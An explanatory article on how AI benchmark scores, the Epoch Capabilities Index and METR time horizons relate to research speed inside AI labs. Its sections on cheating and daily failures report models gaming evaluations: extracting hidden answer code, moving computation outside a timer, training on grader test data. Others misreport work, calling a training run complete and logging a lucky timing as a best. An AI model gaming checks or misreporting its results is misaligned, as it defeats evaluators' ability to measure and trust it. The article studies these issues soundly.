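# Published AI benchmark progress and the speed of research inside AI labs

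## What published scores and research speed each measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, commonly publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, so these scores have become the most visible record of AI progress. The speed of the labs' own research is much harder to see from outside. Knowing it has become more urgent because researchers at the labs now hand part of their work to AI. If AI makes AI research faster, better models arrive sooner, and those models may speed up the research further.

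The scores don't show how strong that effect is. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, argues that public benchmarks show a lot about what AI systems can do, but that measuring how much those systems speed up AI development takes evidence from inside the labs. Forecasters mostly lack that evidence. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, says forecasters usually draw a line through past data and extend it, and objects that the data cover whatever happens to be easy to measure. The AI 2027 scenario, for instance, extended the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate) to estimate when AI would out-code the best humans. Epoch AI says the tasks behind that measure leave out much of the job. Fine-tuning a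 small model, for example, is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

### What goes into a score

Two tests that Anthropic discusses illustrate what a benchmark score measures. In SWE-bench, the model receives a real open-source codebase and bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. In CORE-Bench, it receives the code and data behind a published paper, and has to rerun everything and confirm that the results match. SWE-bench scores rose from low single digits to saturation in two years, and CORE-Bench scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

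A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. This often happens below 100%, because test sets contain ambiguous questions and some that nobody could solve. Scores then stay flat even if models keep improving, so a flat line on a saturated benchmark is not evidence that progress has stopped. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. Testers respond by writing harder tests or by statistically combining many tests into a capability index, which gives each model a single number.

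In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Epoch AI asked researchers what would happen if AI solved the engineering tests of the time, and most predicted that AI research would accelerate significantly. Models have since saturated SWE-bench, which existed when the researchers were interviewed. Further SWE-bench scores can't show whether research accelerated as predicted, because that requires evidence from inside the labs.

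### What AI researchers do all day

Epoch AI's proposal includes a list of more than sixty AI research tasks in six phases. The list is modelled on O\*NET, the database economists use to look up what American jobs involve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the list to sort the lab's own agent usage, and the phase names below come from that paper. The running example is an invented team that wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations.

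1. Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources. Somebody has to judge that calculation errors deserve staff and chips ahead of a dozen other problems.
2. Design: research ideas and engineering specifications. The team proposes a new kind of training exercise and works out how to test it.
3. Build: code and datasets. It writes the training code and generates the exercises.
4. Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users. It starts the training, watches for crashes and keeps the machines healthy.
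5. Analyze: experiments, models, deployments, outside work. It finds out whether the errors fell, and whether something else got worse.
6. Communicate: findings, feedback, status, decisions. It persuades colleagues to put the change into the main model, or tells them to drop it.

Existing benchmarks cover some research skills much better than others. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe that current benchmarks mainly concern software engineering, which is mostly the "build" phase, and neglect generating and ranking research ideas. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) rank research skills from engineering, through conducting experiments, to ideation and, at the top, strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for ideation or strategy. Chan and colleagues do cite an early experiment in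 which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Still, a model's published scores can rise a long way without anyone having tested it on deciding what to research.

The gap matters because the phases depend on each other. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process, so excellent code is of little use if the experiment was badly chosen.

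### Five quantities that people confuse

Discussions of AI research tend to slide between five different numbers. A restaurant can carry all of them.

Suppose a restaurant owner buys a kitchen robot to help improve the menu. The robot completes 95 of 100 chopping, weighing and mixing jobs on the manufacturer's standard test, so its benchmark score is 95%. In the restaurant, it takes over 60% of the steps in preparing a trial dish. This is the automation share, the fraction of the work that the machine does by some stated count, here the number of steps. Those steps are mostly quick ones that used to take up only half of a cook's hands-on time, so each cook can now prepare twice as many trial dishes in the same hours. The productivity uplift, which is how many times as much a worker produces with the machine as without it, is therefore two.

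A new dish used to take 36 days from idea to menu, including 12 days of hands-on cooking. The other 24 went to waiting for the oven and to the owner's tastings, which the robot does not shorten. Cooking now takes 6 days, so the whole process takes 30, and the menu improves 1.2 times as fast as before rather than twice as fast. This figure is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster the machine makes overall progress, with other inputs held fixed.

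In practice, other inputs change too. Suppose a restaurant adds 10 dishes a year, and a robot alone would raise that pace by 20%. In the same year, the owner buys a second oven and hires another cook, which by themselves would have raised the pace by half. The restaurant now adds 18 dishes a year (10 × 1.2 × 1.5), which is its research speed, the progress it makes per unit of time. A regular customer who counts dishes sees a pace 1.8 times the old one and may well credit the robot with the whole increase. A regular who has read only the robot's test result cannot work out the old pace, the new pace, the robot's effect on it, or the effect of the oven and cook.

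The 24 days of waiting illustrate Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Even if the robot did all the hands-on cooking instantly, a dish would still take 24 days, so the multiplier could never exceed 1.5. Similarly, Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as AI increased the amount of code moving through the company.

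The labs' published figures measure different things. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, which is an automation share, counted in lines. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday also measures work handed over, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. Neither number is a progress multiplier, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than its usage figures.

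The share of research work done by AI is an unreliable measure of research speed. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critique of an Anthropic risk report, the AI evaluation non-profit METR warns that research could accelerate substantially well before AI does all of it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even full automation need not set off a self-sustaining acceleration if new ideas keep getting harder to find.

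Research speed is the quantity with the least public data. One way to estimate it is through algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one simple version of this measure, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. But that figure describes the whole field's progress in matching an old, small model. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of efficiency inside the labs among the biggest unknowns.

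### Level and rate

People also confuse a score's level with its rate of increase and its acceleration. The level is the score at a given time, the rate is how much it rises in a year, and acceleration is an increase in that rate. An index that gains 10 points every year sets a record every year, but its progress is steady. If it gains 10 points in each of the first two years and 20 in the third, it has accelerated. Announcements of record scores describe the level, and steady progress can produce a long run of them.

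For quantities that grow by multiplication, steady growth means a constant doubling time rather than a straight line. Something that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold each year, and it accelerates only if the doubling time shrinks. Anthropic claims that this has happened with the length of tasks that AI can complete, which it says now doubles roughly every four months instead of every seven, or 8-fold growth a year. Percentage scores are less useful for detecting acceleration because they flatten near the ceiling even when the models improve at an unchanged pace.

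Two or three recent data points are rarely enough to establish a new rate of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that the company made about half a year's normal progress in two months, and discusses whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Both would look the same on the day of the jump, but after a temporary boost progress would return to its old rate, while a faster trend would continue at about three times that rate.

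A constant rate of benchmark progress does not prove that AI contributes nothing to the research. Cunningham and colleagues review evidence from industries including agriculture and semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort because each advance makes the next one harder. If AI research is similar, AI might already be helping a lot, but only enough to keep progress from slowing. Likewise, a rising rate would not prove that AI was the cause.

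### From one score to the next

A model's benchmark score is evidence that it can do certain tasks. If it can also do them in a real lab, researchers may delegate work to it, which may let each researcher produce more. More output may bring faster progress, which should eventually appear in the published scores of the next model. The model's capability drives these changes inside the lab, while the score only measures that capability and may do so inaccurately. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how directly benchmark gains turn into productivity once a model has to fit into real working practices.

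Some of the gain can also be lost at each later step. A lab may be slow to hand over work that AI could do. Checking the output takes time, and a finished idea may wait for chips to test it on. Toner and colleagues report that researchers often use a new model internally before the public sees it. They class benchmarks as leading indicators, since a capability exists before people adopt it, and signs from inside companies as trailing ones. A score and a staffing figure published in the same month may therefore reflect different stages of the process.

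Cunningham and colleagues describe the central part of this chain as a loop in which better algorithms raise AI capability and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in an input. The strength of a path is the product of its elasticities. If each of four links in a row had an elasticity of 0.7, a 1% gain at the start would produce a gain of only about 0.24% at the end (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). A forecaster who has measured one strong link therefore knows little about the strength of the whole loop.

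The same loop also depends on human researchers, who contribute ideas and labour, and on computing power, which is needed to run experiments, run the AI assistants, and train the final model. Training also needs data. Because these inputs grow at the same time as AI help, their effects are hard to separate from its effects. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter hit a record in August 2026 as use of its coding agent Codex spread, and adds that the computing power available to its researchers had also grown significantly.

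Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives the problem a mathematical form, with a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises later research productivity when nothing limits the effect, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after the development process, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1 they fade. Extra computing power or staff speeds everything up in this model, but it scales the feedback and the growing difficulty equally, so R does not change. A lab with R below 1 can therefore progress very fast by spending more, while a lab with R above 1 may not show anything unusual yet. Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark line alone cannot distinguish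 the two cases, and that doing so would require estimating the feedback and the growing difficulty over several successive development cycles.

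## How benchmark results become an estimate of pace

Burtsev's argument takes the slope of the benchmark line as given, but individual benchmarks saturate too soon to measure it. Epoch AI points out that a hard test also can't distinguish a weak model from a far weaker one, because both score close to zero. To track progress over several years, Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and METR converts test results into human working time.

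### One scale for many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind the ECI. They give each AI model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two numbers, its difficulty and its slope. The score they expect is:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises as capability increases from there, and it is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

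With this formula, researchers can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that a third model links them. Suppose three invented models take two invented tests, both with a slope of 1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

With a slope of 1, the formula rearranges to capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)). If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, model A has a capability of 0 and model B a capability of 2. B scored 27% on the hard test, so its capability is 1 below that test's difficulty, which must be 3. C scored 73% on the hard test, so its capability is 1 above that difficulty, at 4. C is therefore 2 ahead of B, although directly comparing C's 73% on the hard test with B's 88% on the easy one would rank B higher. The formula also gives the missing scores, about 5%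 for A on the hard test and about 98% for C on the easy one.

The result depends heavily on the slope. If the hard test had a slope of 0.5, the same scores would put its difficulty at 4 and C at 6, doubling C's lead over B. Four scores are too few to determine the slope, so we would need scores from more models on both tests.

Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the 255 capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences in capability affect a score, so the zero point and the size of a unit are free choices. They fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses different numbers for the same kind of scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One of the original units is about 24 ECI points.

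A single number predicts a model's scores fairly well, though it can't describe everything the model does. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variation on average. Some of its errors form a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

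According to Epoch AI, the current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. METR's time horizons are among the 59, so the ECI and METR's trend are not fully independent evidence when they agree.

### From task times to a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. Its current set, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. An AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

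The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. In a March 2026 analysis, METR gives the formula:

probability of success = logistic(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the same as the ECI formula, with ln *h* as capability and ln *t* as difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, whereas Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores.

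If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, its odds of success are *h* divided by *t*. Its odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4, or 20%, on a four-hour task. Its 50% horizon is therefore 60 minutes and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With a β of 0.6, the 50% horizon would stay the same, but the 80% horizon would fall to six minutes. Real models show a similar, roughly tenfold gap. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at little more than one hour.

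Both values come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR warns that a model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model improves on tasks it rarely completes. That improvement makes the curve shallower, so it reaches 80% at a shorter task.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long a model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the code in question,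 so an employee who knows a project well would often be quicker.

### How fast the lines rise

The ECI calculation uses neither release dates nor computing power, but Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best available model rose almost linearly over time, by about 0.55 of their units a year. When they allowed the slope to change once, the line fit best with the change in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. In a later analysis with data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI estimated rates of about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward, but cautioned that the values from before 2023 are very uncertain.

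The bend roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. An Epoch AI analysis of data from September 1, 2026 separates models by type instead of by date. It puts progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning models that led before them. The best score rose in a nearly straight line from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On this evidence, the public frontier is moving more than twice as fast as it did in 2023, but it has not kept accelerating since reasoning models arrived.

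Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each measure's record and checked how well each curve predicted scores from the following months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall on the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data available in April 2026 could not rule out a continuing speed-up.

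A single score is weak evidence of pace. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at 14 points a year. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index with new data. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the 2024 speed-up and 153.1 in its September 2026 analysis.

METR's figures leave more room for dispute, because the doubling time depends on the starting year and on the set of tasks. METR published these values in January 2026:

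| Models released since | Doubling time, older 170 tasks | Doubling time, current 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Both rates come from METR's estimates. The faster rates are based on shorter periods with fewer models, so chance affects them more. For the period since 2023, the 95% interval of the old estimate (129 to 211 days) overlaps widely with that of the new one (107 to 161 days).

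Changing the tasks alone shortened that doubling time by a fifth. It lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the estimated horizons of recent models by up to a quarter and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction should make the January doubling times somewhat longer.

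On November 20, METR published a new round of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and it finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Earlier that month, METR also reported on progress inside Anthropic. METR's central estimate was about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That estimate is a ratio of slopes and partly reflects unreleased models, so it can't come from public scores alone.

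### Steady on one scale, accelerating on another

Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the ECI rose from about 126 to 150, or 24 points. In METR's January 2026 values, the time horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes between the same two models, a factor of 61 or about six doublings. One doubling of the horizon therefore corresponds to roughly four ECI points, though this estimate is based on only two models.

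The first 12 of the 24 points raise the horizon from 3.5 minutes to about 27, a gain of 24 minutes. The next 12 raise it to 214, a gain of 187. A plot of ECI points therefore shows steady progress between the two models, while a plot of minutes shows a much larger gain in the second step. Both plots are correct, because a straight line on the ECI is an exponential curve in minutes.

The relation also holds for more than two models. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to many of them:

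time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The fit accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon and implies one doubling for about every 4.5 ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. But the ratio depends on the tasks used. On METR's older tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, which is only 4.7 doublings for the 24 ECI points between them, or about 5.1 points per doubling.

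Because of this, anyone claiming that progress has accelerated needs to specify the scale. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's horizons before testing for acceleration, so a constant doubling time counted as steady progress. It found a 40% acceleration in the horizon, dated to October 2024, and a 90% acceleration in the ECI, dated to April 2024. Since the 2024 speed-up appears on both scales, it is less likely to be an artifact of one of them, but its size remains unclear.

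Neither scale is clearly the true one. *General capability*, an essay on how people draw these charts, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Statistical assumptions determine the distance between two ECI scores. Minutes of human work are easier to interpret, but it isn't obvious that going from one hour to two is as large an advance as going from 100 hours to 200.

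The choice affects forecasts. METR's January note mentions a model by the AI Futures group in which one parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon becomes. Changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and such tasks have become scarce. The January set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, none of them longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the results show only that its horizon is longer than those tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

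Close to that limit, a better record can lower the estimate. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model actually fails a few trivial tasks, and fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Using other reasonable curves lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

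The human times are also unreliable. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, by someone who wrote one of the tasks, reports that METR's data list the easy version of that task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR expects such errors to make the horizons of the best models come out too high, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those that someone overestimated. It suggests, with great uncertainty, that correcting for this could lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%.

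Outside critics have raised stronger objections. *How to game the METR plot* argues that most of the 2025 horizon values depended on just 14 tasks, those lasting one to four hours. It adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours but received a horizon of 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours and those failures pulled the fitted curve down. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the group of human testers as small and biased.

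These objections weaken conclusions about recent progress much more than conclusions about the long-run trend. A factor-of-two error in one model's horizon amounts to one doubling, which changes the estimated rate by about a sixth over the six doublings from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but by a third over one recent year with three doublings. In its January note, METR accordingly stands by the long-run trend and puts little weight on the exact horizon of any one model. It also concedes that errors in the long tasks could have led it to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. Anyone trying to tell whether AI has begun to speed up AI research needs the recent rate, which is less reliable than the long-run rate.

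One response is to stop relying on the curve. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR instead based its capability testing on five chosen tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

### Cheating, leaks and broken questions

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and arrived at three answers. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

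| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The lowest and highest values are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The entire difference comes from the scoring rule. METR considered none of the three values robust, and judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The ECI is consistent with that judgment, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, slightly below Claude Fable 5.

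Leaked questions are harder to spot than cheating. If a test's questions or answers are public, a lab may train on them by accident, and the score then partly measures memory. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out barely changes the 50% horizon for most models, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of tasks about optimising machine-learning code, which the model seems unusually good at. METR suspects that the drop occurred because a few tasks carry so much weight, rather than because of memorisation. Even if that is right, the horizon still depends on whether those few tasks are included.

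Faulty questions limit the score a model can reach. Reviewers found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and in 40% of those in Tier 4. Epoch AI corrects for this by treating the highest attainable score as 100%, so with 43% of the problems faulty, a raw score of 40% counts as about 70%. Until someone finds the errors, this correction can't be made. A model that has solved every sound problem then appears to be stuck at 57%, and the ECI calculation will underestimate its capability.

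### Which skills get counted

The ECI also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that arbitrary choices affect the result. For instance, a benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice. For 14 of the 59 benchmarks in the current index, Epoch AI uses scores reported by developers, who choose which scores to publish. Anthropic's internal version of the index, the AECI, adds unpublished benchmarks, so its points can't be converted into public ECI points.

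The choice of benchmarks can determine whether progress appears to accelerate. Epoch AI's April 2026 study found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best. Epoch AI suggests that labs have not aimed their recent training at such conditions, but adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in pace. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so labs can train models on huge numbers of practice problems.

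Time horizons differ between fields even more than their growth rates do. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes on visual computer-use tasks.

METR's November 2026 update goes some way towards measuring work that no program can grade. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, as its own researchers do, and that METR staff found none of the designs useful.

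## How well test scores predict success on real research tasks

Models that can't yet design a useful test of AI ability still score very highly on most published tests of research skill. These results are consistent because the published tests cover only a narrow part of a researcher's job.

### What research benchmarks ask for

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys the best-known tests. RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine learning engineering problems under time limits. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. In OpenAI's PaperBench, agents must reproduce a published paper's results, as in CORE-Bench, but they don't get the code and have to rebuild the experiments from the text. The newer MLS-Bench is closer to original research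 because agents must devise a better method, though they may change only a small part of the program.

In all of these tests, someone other than the agent has chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. Of the six phases of AI research, the tests cover two well (building and running), two partly (design and analysis), and two hardly at all (deciding and communicating). For example, an agent in a Kaggle contest doesn't have to decide whether the contest is worth entering. It also doesn't have to persuade anyone that its result matters, because the leaderboard ranks it.

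### When passing stops being informative

Anthropic built its own set of research tasks to help rule out the possibility that a model could dramatically speed up AI research. A model that fails at small research problems probably can't do that, so failure was reassuring. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model can, because a researcher also needs skills that the tasks don't involve.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which the lab reported the model's test results in April, shows that the tasks have stopped being reassuring. For each one, Anthropic had estimated what score a skilled person would reach in a given number of hours:

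| Task | Claude Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level chip program | 399× | 4× in 1 hour, 200× in 8, 300× in 40 |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 51.9× | 4× in 4 to 8 hours |
| Forecast a time series (lower is better) | 4.55 | 5.3 in 40 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot | 30.87 | 12 in 4 hours |
| Write a new compiler | 77.2% | 90% in 40 hours |

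The model missed only the compiler threshold. Progress was especially fast on the training task, where Claude Opus 4 had averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025.

A person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×, but Anthropic gives no human time for 51.9×, so the higher score doesn't represent 13 times as many hours of work. The software around the model also affects the score. On the chip program, the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190× with the standard tools and 427× with an experimental set, more than Mythos Preview reached with the standard tools.

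Some attempts also cheated in ways Anthropic had not seen on these tasks before. In the training task, the model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timer. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such attempts and had people check the highest scores.

Anthropic also asked 18 people what they thought of the model. One believed it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Both numbers fell for the previous model when Anthropic discussed the answers with respondents, and it suspected the same would have happened here. The weaknesses respondents reported included managing a vague task over a week, understanding the organisation's priorities and verifying work.

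The sample was only eighteen people, but the margin was wide. Anthropic relied more on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they used the model. The officer concluded that it was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admits that the basis for this judgment is hard to make clear to outsiders. The evidence for a gap between the model's test results and its ability to do the job therefore comes partly from insiders' impressions.

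### What goes wrong in daily use

To make those impressions more concrete, Anthropic published three failures from its own work.

In one case, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting chip optimisations to a different kind of chip. The model built it around a technique that Anthropic's production models didn't use, and it had never checked whether they did. When the user asked for a triple check, four more errors turned up, including a function the model had invented. The model later reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target number of steps for the number completed.

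In another case, a user asked whether Anthropic's API would accept two user messages in a row. The model said yes, but gave a wrong explanation of why the existing code avoided this. It then changed its answer to no, citing an outdated passage it recalled from the documentation. The user told it to try, and a single request, which the model could have sent at the start, showed that its first answer was right.

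The last case involved making a program faster. After finishing the real improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which timed identical code again to try to get a faster reading by chance. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. The error is only 1.4%, but a researcher comparing many small improvements could easily adopt changes that do nothing.

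Anthropic chose these examples from internal reports of problems because it considered them representative and easy to share, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Several employees had worked full-time on these weaknesses for months, and Anthropic doesn't expect better instructions to fix them in general. A benchmark can easily miss them because its grader checks the final answer, so the model doesn't have to. A rule that counts the fastest time would also reward the lucky measurement.

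### Finding ideas and choosing the next step

Other tests are closer to research because the model has to find the method itself. External testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem whose solution was unpublished. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Based on human attempts at a simpler version, the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement those four.

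The model missed the final insight and did not complete the whole task. The testers blamed a lack of time, but also the model's poor judgment of its own ideas, too little testing of hypotheses and overconfident conclusions. It might have done better with more time, so they treat the result as a lower bound. They also warn that the problem suits AI unusually well because it has a well-defined scope and quick feedback and depends little on other people's code or earlier research.

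In a larger project in April 2026, Anthropic gave teams of Claude agents even more freedom and asked them to find out how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far a method raised the strong model from the weak supervisor's performance towards the strong model's own performance when trained on correct answers. If those two levels were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

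That is a remarkable result, although the agents had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in a normal week. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. Anthropic calls the project open-ended because the agents designed every experiment, but Kirgis and colleagues class it with the automatically scored tasks. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents could always tell from a score whether an experiment had brought them closer to the goal.

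Anthropic has also tested how well models choose what to do next. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher took an unproductive detour. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

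Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice had gone badly, and says the comparison isn't like for like, so the 51% does not mean that Opus 4.5 matched the researchers. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. If a model does better on 64 of those and worse on 36, replacing the researcher's choices gains 28 good decisions. But if the model also does worse on 5% of the other 900, it loses 45, and the research is worse off overall.

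The improvement between models is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments. There were only 129 moments, so each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and the size of the improvement is uncertain. Claude also judged the answers, and it may give higher scores to the kind of step that a Claude model proposes.

### Research without a scoring rule

To evaluate AI on research that no program can score, some developers submit AI-written papers to conferences. Kirgis and colleagues consider acceptance weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and because reviewing is inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

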